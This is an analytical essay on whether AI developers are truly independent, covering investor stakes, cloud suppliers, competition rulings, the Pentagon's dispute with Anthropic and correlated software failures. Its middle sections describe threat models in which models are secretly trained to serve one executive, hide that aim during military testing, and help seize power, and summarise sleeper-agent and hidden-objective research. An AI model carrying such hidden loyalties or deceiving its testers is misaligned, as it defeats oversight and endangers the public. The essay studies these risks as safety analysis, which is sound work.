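Other economists have re-examined the same industry and disagreed. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) pointed out that the index combines who owns the airlines with how many passengers each one carries. When they separated the two, they found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. Their results also depended on how they treated bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders have little say while creditors and a court are in charge. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) built a model in which each airline's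 owners could affect its fares directly and found no evidence that they did. Azar and his co-authors have defended their findings. In the breakfast cereal industry, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found that prices were more consistent with each company maximising its own profit than with it taking account of its shareholders' other holdings.

The airline result is therefore weak support for worrying about every investor that owns shares in two AI developers. It is also an imperfect guide to Google and Anthropic. A fund manager has to influence an airline's executives before fares can change, and nobody has shown convincingly how that happens. Google sets the price of its own models, so the theory is stronger in that case, but there is no comparable study of AI prices. The stakes didn't prevent the steep fall in prices that the OECD measured, though nobody knows whether prices would have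 fallen further without them.

### Suppliers that also compete

A cloud company that sells its own AI models can hurt a rival developer without improving those models. Salop and Scheffman set out the general idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If a company makes its rivals' supplies more expensive or harder to get, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can then raise its own price even if no rival goes out of business. Competition lawyers call it *foreclosure* when a supplier shuts rivals out of something they need or the customers they need to reach.

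Refusing to supply has a cost, though, because the supplier loses a customer. Suppose a cloud company rents chips to a developer and makes $20 of profit for each person who uses the developer's model. If it stops renting them out, it loses that $20 per user, but some users move to its own model, where it earns $50 from each. Refusal is profitable only if more than 40% of users switch. If the cloud company also owns 13.7% of the developer, and the developer earns $30 per user, refusal costs the cloud company about $4 more per user, and the share who must switch rises to about 48%.

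In this invented example, owning part of a developer gives the cloud company a reason to keep supplying it. It also gives the company a reason to stop supplying other developers that rent from the same cloud, since users who leave them may go to the developer it partly owns. The US Supreme Court ruled against a tie of this kind in 1957. The chemical company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabric, and the Court held that the stake broke US merger law because it threatened to keep other suppliers out.

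In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about their AI partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment in the three partnerships at more than $20 billion at the time.

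FTC staff raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit computing capacity for developers other than its partner. They reported no case of a company doing this deliberately, but they found that capacity had been short. One of the cloud companies wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share, which encouraged hoarding. A start-up that can't get chips loses out whether the supplier wants to harm it or has run out.

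Developers also find it hard to leave a supplier. OpenAI agreed to move its software to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Mondaq's *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal about Power, Optionality and Value*, a legal commentary, argues that this technical dependence can outlast a contract, because companies can renegotiate a contract but still have to do the engineering.

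Smaller customers may be freer to switch cloud providers. Deepak Dhanak, co-founder of the software company Rocket, told Financial Express that a firm that can easily move between Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds can get a better price by threatening to leave. That strategy is sensible for a company that builds products on other people's models, but it would be much harder for a developer that has designed its next model around one supplier's chips.

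The supplier may also learn things that a competitor normally wouldn't. According to FTC staff, at least one cloud company regularly received potentially sensitive financial and business information, and one company's internal document described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run online catalogues where customers can rent models from many developers. At least one of them tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' and used the figures in business decisions. A cloud company could use such data to decide which kind of model to build next.

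Some of the contracts restricted competition more directly. In at least one partnership, the developer's own service could not release a new model before it was available on the partner's cloud, or offer substantially better models to attract customers. This gave customers less reason to buy directly from the developer, even though the cloud company didn't control it.

Information can also pass between companies through their boards. FTC staff noted that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. US law generally bars a person from being a director of two competing corporations, and OpenAI and Microsoft were becoming competitors during that period. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board and gave up the seat in 2024.

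The FTC's commissioners agreed to publish the report but disagreed about its value. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of essential supplies. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the part on possible harms and advised readers to skip it or treat it with great scepticism. The study covered only three partnerships and five companies, and staff had written that analysing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. He was right about that limit, but the descriptions of the contracts come from the companies' own documents and don't depend on the predictions of harm.

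### Three British decisions

The CMA looked at the same three partnerships and did not open a full investigation into any of them. It had a different reason each time.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for review. Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies didn't meet the alternative test, which is based on their share of a market. Two months later the CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

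The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) took longest, running from a request for comments in December 2023 to a decision in March 2025. As Macfarlanes explains, the CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. A new review therefore required Microsoft to have gained a higher level of control, and the CMA didn't believe it had. According to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, stressed that the decision concerned jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

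So the CMA believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI but did not control it, and never ruled on whether that influence harmed competition. The Amazon decision is even less informative today, because Anthropic has grown so much since then that its UK sales probably exceed the threshold, which is now £100 million.

The CMA has since come closer to addressing the supply problem. In July 2025 it finished a separate investigation of cloud computing and concluded that competition wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending, and technical barriers and fees for moving data made it hard to switch providers. An inquiry panel recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over large digital companies, which don't require a merger.

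### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding tool whose users can choose among models from several developers. In 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, bought Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI and SpaceX have different owners and leaders. OpenAI was willing to sell to Cursor when Cursor belonged to its founders and investors, but decided to stop after a competitor bought Cursor. OpenAI's own ownership had not changed.

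A company might have an innocent reason for such a decision. Cursor sends its suppliers many programming tasks and sees how each model handles them, which could help xAI improve its own models. The decision could also make a rival's product less attractive, because programmers who want OpenAI's models would have to use another tool, such as the one OpenAI sells. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell these motives apart, and a company can have both.

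The harm to customers depends mainly on what else they can use. Cursor can still offer models from Anthropic and Google if those companies are willing to supply it. But if every leading developer refused, its users would be left with xAI's models and whatever others Cursor could build or obtain. Tools like Cursor also make it easier to switch between developers, since a programmer can pick a different model from a menu. When a developer owns the tool and its rivals stop supplying models to it, programmers have to do more work to compare their models.

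Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2025, when it sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

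US law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, and the Supreme Court kept the exceptions narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). EU law can require a dominant company to supply a rival, but under *Bronner* (1998) the rival generally has to show that it can't do without the product. Cursor would struggle to show this while other good models are on sale, but a developer that loses most of its chips would have an easier argument.

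### How many rivals are enough?

Small towns offer some of the best evidence on how many competitors a market needs. Bresnahan and Reiss, in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), studied doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated towns in the western United States. They lacked good profit data for most of these businesses, so they looked at how large a town had to be to support one firm, then two, then three.

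A town needed roughly 900 people to support one doctor and 3,500 to support two. If the second doctor hadn't affected prices, about twice as many people would have been enough. Competition probably cut the profit on each patient, so each doctor needed more patients to stay in business, though the second doctor may also have faced higher costs, which the method can't fully rule out. Three doctors needed about 5,800 people and four needed about 7,700, or around 1,900 per doctor in both cases, so the fourth doctor seems to have made little difference to competition. Across the five trades, most of the change in competition came with the second or third firm, and once a town had three to five firms, another one had little effect.

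The same number may not apply to AI, even though the United States has about that many leading developers. When a competitor raises its prices, a tyre dealer can order more tyres, but an AI developer needs spare chips to take on new customers.

Imagine 100 customers and two developers that can each serve 60. If one developer raises its price, the other can take only 60 customers, so the first can charge the remaining 40 a great deal. With three developers of the same size, the other two can serve 120 between them, so every customer can switch. If a chip shortage then cuts each developer's capacity to 40, any two can serve only 80, and each developer has 20 customers who can't switch.

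Regulators of electricity markets use this idea because power is hard to store and a power station has a fixed maximum output. They call a supplier *pivotal* if its rivals can't meet demand without it. A pivotal supplier can push up the price even in a market with many companies. No one has published a similar calculation for frontier AI, and it would be difficult because developers can move chips from training new models to serving customers.

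Shared suppliers make the problem worse. If two developers depend on the same cloud and it has no spare chips, neither can expand when the other raises its price. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, according to the FTC staff report. Compute independence therefore matters for competition even when no supplier behaves badly. Two developers renting from different clouds with spare capacity put more pressure on prices than four waiting for the same delivery of chips.

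The number of rivals also depends on the customer. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, so a Texas agency can't threaten to switch to it, however cheap it is, although a private company in Texas can. Apart from such bans, buyers have little reason to care whether two sellers answer to the same government.

### Copies can still compete on price

Competition also needs surprisingly little lineage independence. A cheap imitation can take customers from the original precisely because it does the same job.

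DeepSeek's R1 model is the most famous example, though the facts are in dispute. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1 (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1 model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI. If OpenAI was right, R1 was partly derived from OpenAI's own models, but that would not have stopped OpenAI's customers from switching to it for about one twenty-seventh of the price.

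Competition from copies has limits. A student model needs a teacher, so it usually arrives later and puts little pressure on the price of the newest model. The teacher's developer can also make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts. And if copies appear quickly enough, developers may spend less on new models because they have less time to earn the money back. Cheap copies can therefore help this year's customers but leave later customers with worse models than they would otherwise have had. But a fault the student inherits from its teacher, such as a tendency to make the same mistake in tax law, wouldn't stop either developer from cutting its price.

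### Would these rivals exist without their investors?

The strongest defence of the big technology companies' stakes is that their investments funded competitors that customers can now choose. OpenAI was a research laboratory short of money and computing power when Microsoft first invested in 2019, as Mondaq points out. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Anthropic's models now compete with those of Amazon and Google, which both helped finance it.

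In the simple model above, the price is 0.333 with two firms and no stakes. If one of them makes such an investment, paying for a third firm and keeping 13.7% of it, the price falls to 0.259. Three fully separate firms would charge 0.250, so the stake raises the price slightly, but customers are still much better off than with two firms.

The US Justice Department came to accept a version of this argument in its case against Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a sale could have unintended consequences, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments.

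The defence assumes that the money had to come from a competitor. That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing power for the two developers they studied, and few other investors could offer both. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and those buyers have no rival products or cloud contracts with it. A developer of Anthropic's size no longer needs a competitor's money to exist, although it may still need a competitor's chips. A smaller developer that can't sell shares to the public might still need an investment from Google or Amazon to enter the market.

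## Which kind does a check on a would-be power grabber need?

A developer can put pressure on a competitor's prices just by offering customers an alternative. To check a power grab, it has to find out what someone is planning and then oppose that person, who may be able to cancel its contracts, switch off its computers or send it a legal order.

### The case for several projects

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways a merger would concentrate power. It would remove rivals that could expose misconduct and give one project all the chips that its members had used separately. The merged project would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can become far more involved in one project than in five.

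Davidson and colleagues consider exclusive access to AI far more capable than today's, which could outdo human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. If several groups had such a system, each could use it to defend itself against the others. But if only one group had it, the others might not know, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. A lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does most of the research that improves AI.

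Having several developers wouldn't remove this danger, because access can also narrow inside a company. A chief executive could demand a version of the model without safety limits or monitoring. As AI takes over engineers' work, fewer people would be around to notice. But rival companies would at least have comparable tools.

A single project's founding law could build in checks by licensing many companies to adapt and sell its models, banning the project from lobbying or investing in the media, and having legislators and courts oversee it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that such measures could help, but argue that they would be easier to reverse because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals, while the leaders of a lone project could do the same without that risk and cite security as the reason.

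This answer works well for access to models but less well for other checks. Competition gives a company no particular reason to divide authority among its executives or open its records to legislators, so those checks depend on policy, however many companies there are. The number of companies also depends partly on policy. A government strong enough to override the rules of a single project might also be able to merge five projects into one. Hadshar and Davidson call the whole question very unclear, and their best guess is that a single project would probably be worse.

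### Secret loyalties

A chief executive who wanted a loyal army could start long before any army bought his product. In the route Davidson and colleagues describe, he first replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tells them to train the next model to serve him secretly. Each later model passes this loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the military buys drones or robots that run on one of these models. The military would test them first, but a system with a hidden aim could behave well during the tests, and the testers might have weaker AI than the company.

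Researchers have already built crude versions of such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

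A rival developer is usually in the same position as the team that failed. It can buy a competitor's product but can't inspect how it was made. Its expertise would therefore help less than Forethought's argument implies, unless the law gave it or an outside auditor deeper access. One team's failure is weak evidence, though, and a real secret loyalty might be easier or harder to find than the aim in the experiment.

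Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one developer's hidden loyalty can't affect the whole force. They warn that having several manufacturers isn't enough if they all rely on the same AI project. Suppose an army buys drones from three companies, and all three use one developer's AI to design the control software. That developer's chief executive could corrupt all three fleets, even though the companies have different owners and managers, because their software lacks lineage independence.

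Even a real split between developers may not prevent a coup. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. If four developers each supply a quarter of an army's robots, one developer's robots could be enough to take the capital unless the others are able to stop them and have orders to do so.

### Four conditions for a check

A rival developer can check a power grab only if four things are true. The rival must learn of the attempt in time. It must have AI roughly as capable as the grabber's, or its defences will be too weak. It must be willing to resist, which could cost it a lot of money. And it must be free to act, meaning the grabber can't stop it with a legal order, a vote on its board or by switching off its servers.

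Suppose each condition has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. The chance that one rival resists is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

With n rivals whose chances don't affect one another, the chance that at least one resists is

1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)ⁿ

For ten rivals, this comes to about 94%.

Now suppose that all ten depend on the same government or the same cloud company, so that either all of them are free to act or none is. The chance that they are free is still 70%, but it is now a single event:

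0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.7³)ⁿ]

With ten rivals, the chance that at least one resists falls to about 69%. Adding more rivals raises it toward 70% but never above that.

| Number of rivals | All four conditions separate | Freedom to act shared by all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 94% | 69% |
| 20 | 99.6% | Just under 70% |

Five fully independent rivals are more likely to provide resistance than any number of rivals that one person can stop. If ten rivals are under shared control, adding ten more raises the chance of resistance by only one percentage point. Raising the chance that the group is free to act from 70% to 90% would add about twenty points.

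Rivals can share the other conditions too. If all ten would hear of the attempt from the same whistleblower and depend on the same government, the chance that at least one resists is about 49%.

The 70% figure is invented, and real values would differ by condition. The calculation also counts a rival as resisting whether or not it succeeds. But the ceiling exists whatever the values are, because the chance that any rival resists can't be higher than the chance that a condition all the rivals share holds.

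### Different grabbers, different kinds of independence

What a rival needs to be independent of depends on who is trying to take power.

| Who is trying | How they could stop rivals | Independence that decides the matter | Independence that is irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of a developer | Secrecy and a technical lead | Decision | Jurisdictional |
| Head of a government | Legal orders, lost contracts, prosecution | Jurisdictional | Ownership |
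| A compute supplier | Cutting off chips or cloud capacity | Compute | Lineage |
| A group spanning several firms | Control from inside | Decision, in practice as well as on paper | Lineage |

The head of one developer has no authority over the staff of another. Competitors with their own leaders can refuse his requests, hire his worried employees and publish what they know. They can do this from the same country, and being there may even help, because they can take their evidence to its police and courts. If he is using a model that is secretly loyal to him, lineage matters as well, since a rival's model trained on its outputs might have copied the loyalty.

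A head of government can put pressure on every developer in the country at once. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. Officials can also restrict or delay a model's release, as they did twice in the summer of 2026, and agencies can stop buying from a company. These powers leave a serious gap in the case for having several American projects, because most of the risk in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government.

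Developers abroad can ignore the order but may fail on the other conditions. DeepSeek doesn't answer to Washington, but it would know less about events there, has fewer good chips and might need Beijing's approval to act. Americans might also distrust any warning it gave. Mistral has a friendlier home government but far less computing power than the American leaders. A foreign developer can also lose its independence through its suppliers, because an American order can reach a French company that rents chips from an American cloud. Courts, legislatures and state governments may be better placed to resist a president, and most of what they do doesn't require a frontier model.

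A cloud company that also trains its own models could weaken a rival and strengthen itself at the same time. Suppose the company uses 50,000 chips for its own AI and rents 30,000 to a rival that has 60,000 in total. If it takes the rented chips back, it has 80,000 and the rival has 30,000. The rival goes from having more chips than its supplier to having less than half as many.

Contracts offer little protection against someone willing to break the law. An agreement may require 90 days' notice, as SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic do, but a supplier trying to seize power could switch the machines off and leave a court to award damages later. A developer could protect itself better by keeping a ready-to-run copy of its model with a second supplier. How each company trained its models makes no difference here, as with any power cut.

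A group with members in several companies is the hardest to guard against. Suppose the leaders of six out of ten rivals secretly join the plot. If the other four are fully independent, the chance that at least one resists is 67%, down from 94% with ten. An outsider who counted ten chief executives would miss the change. Buying models with completely different lineages wouldn't help either, because the conspirators in each company could train its models to be loyal to the same group. Contact between companies lets safety staff warn one another, but it also gives plotters an excuse to meet.

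### What divided armies show

Rulers who fear their own generals often use *counterbalancing*, which means keeping some armed forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, outside the regular military chain of command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, tested whether this works, using data on security forces across countries and over time and sixteen case studies.

She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to fight the plotters. The difficulty of coordinating a coup across separate forces mattered less. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, so even a moderate reduction in that rate could matter a great deal to a ruler.

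However, counterbalancing didn't reduce the number of coup attempts. De Bruin told Hamilton College, where she teaches, that it can even provoke them by creating resentment in the armed forces. It also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* draws on data from 110 countries and compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war.

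These findings are most relevant when the head of one developer tries to take over a country. They suggest that rivals are useful mainly because they have something to lose, which supports Forethought's argument that competitors have a motive to expose each other. They also suggest that rivals may not deter takeover attempts. But rulers who expect a coup may be more likely to counterbalance, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

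The comparison works badly when the person seizing power is a head of government. Presidential guards exist to keep the ruler in office, so they are likely to be on his side. AI developers also have no troops. A developer that resisted could publish a warning, refuse an order or help people who do have weapons, but it couldn't defend a parliament building. And an AI workforce built to obey one person might never weigh what it would gain or lose by fighting, as soldiers can.

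Research on armies also suggests that timing matters. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that a military may retaliate when a dictator begins to divide it. A government might face a similar problem if it waited until one developer was dominant before building up its competitors.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded to use a US developer's product for any lawful purpose. The developer refused, and its competitors had to decide how to respond. The dispute was not an attempted power grab, but it tests a safeguard that Davidson and colleagues had proposed, which is for developers to write limits on government use into their contracts. They thought such limits would be hard to remove because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its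 own.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its limits on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", which extended the demand to all developers.

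On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. He also told the company that the department had "many other vendors" and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department.

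Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between these customers. A head of government could therefore use legal power to cut off a developer's compute without owning a data centre. But the formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March excluded it only from supplying national security systems, and the three cloud companies continued to supply it.

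### How the rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He also said he had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. In a memo to his staff, which the press later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

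Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a brief they signed in their personal capacities, which is listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the end of March, no rival frontier developer had filed a brief in that case under its own name.

Anthropic's competitors knew about the demand and had capable models, but those models also made Anthropic easier to replace. For example, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

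The earlier calculation gave the chance that at least one rival would resist. But a government looking only for a supplier needs just one developer to agree, so refusals leave it without a supplier only if every developer refuses. If each has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all of them refuse 34% of the time with three developers, 17% with five and 3% with ten. A sole supplier would have had more bargaining power than Anthropic did, though the government would also have had more reason to compel it.

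The government has a democratic argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and a private company with such a veto would hold considerable power that nobody had elected it to use. One of his officials said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions to its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

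### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

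The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but decided that the law didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

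The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies can still use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the government needed to win only once to create risks for contractors that rely on Anthropic.

Katsas's reasoning, like the worry about secret loyalties, concerns a developer that could build hidden behaviour into a model the military relies on. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, but the majority thought it might enforce them in ways the department couldn't see. A court that accepts this fear without proof of bad intent makes it riskier for any developer to limit what a government can do with its models.

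Anthropic had warned that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but by November it was able to raise a record sum from investors. It had a large business outside government, and the California court had blocked the broadest measures within a month. Private customers and a judge contributed much more to its survival than rival developers did.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, a developer that limits lawful military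 uses will risk losing its own defence contracts and its place in other contractors' products, even if its reasons are sincere.

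## Why do separately built systems fail together?

Engineers often protect a machine through *redundancy*, which means giving it more copies of a part than it needs. An aircraft with three flight computers can compare their outputs and follow the majority, so one faulty computer does no harm. Anyone who wants several AI developers so that their systems won't all fail at once is relying on the same idea.

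Suppose each computer gets 1 calculation in 100 wrong, and the failures are statistically independent. The majority is then wrong only when two or three computers fail on the same calculation:

P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.01, this comes to about 298 failures in a million calculations, compared with 10,000 for a single computer. But if the three computers always failed together, voting would not reduce the number of failures.

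Physical parts wear out at different times, so it is often reasonable to assume that they fail independently. But every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes, and the same input triggers them. In the late 1970s the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy, *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. Chen and Avizienis hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

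### Some inputs are harder than others

Two teams that never communicate can still make mistakes in the same places because they are solving the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Different teams might write many different programs for the same task. For each input x, t(x) is the chance that one of these programs, picked at random, fails on x. An easy input has a t(x) close to 0, while an input that most teams forget to consider has a high t(x).

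Now pick two programs separately. On any one input, both fail with probability t(x) × t(x), because neither team influenced the other. To find how often both fail in normal use, average this over all the inputs that users send, writing E for the average:

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The first term, (E[t])², is the average failure rate squared, which is what independence predicts. The second term is the variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance is never negative, so on average two programs chosen this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

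Suppose 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs, and each of the others defeats one program in a thousand:

E[t] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

E[t²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025

If the two programs, which each fail on 0.6% of inputs, failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0036% of inputs. The actual rate is about 70 times higher, even though no team copied from another. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

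Voting doesn't help much in this example. On a hard input, a majority of three programs fails half the time, as often as a single program does. Across all inputs, three voting programs fail about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the three would fail only about 0.01% of the time. Voting makes failure more likely on an input that more than half of all programs fail on. If 60% of programs fail on it, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time, and a larger panel fails even more often.

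Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Having five programs vote cuts that rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these figures because hardly anyone had measured how difficulty varies between inputs.

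### Teams that use different methods

The model assumes that both programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to teams that deliberately work in different ways. The idea, as Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains, is that different methods may find different inputs hard. If method A fails on input x with probability t_A(x) and method B with probability t_B(x), then

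P(both fail) = E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can therefore fail together *less* often than independence predicts.

If each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, with no overlap, and the other numbers stay the same, the two programs fail together on about 0.000011 of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected under independence. But if the methods share just a tenth of their hard inputs, joint failures rise to about 0.00026, seven times the independent rate.

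Bishop describes a project on software for nuclear reactor protection in which two programs had faults in similar functions. One fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0, so they never caused failures together. But other pairs of faults in the project caused failures together far more often than chance would predict.

This gives a mathematical reason to care about lineage independence. Two companies that train similar models on similar data are probably closer to Eckhardt and Lee's single pool than to Littlewood and Miller's two methods, even if their owners and managers are completely separate.

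### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s some safety systems relied on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results differed. Swedish railways turned signals red if their two programs gave different results. Neither arrangement could catch a mistake that both programs made in the same way.

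Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program for an imaginary missile defence system, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each version had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but weren't allowed to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

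Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

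Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed on the same input.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

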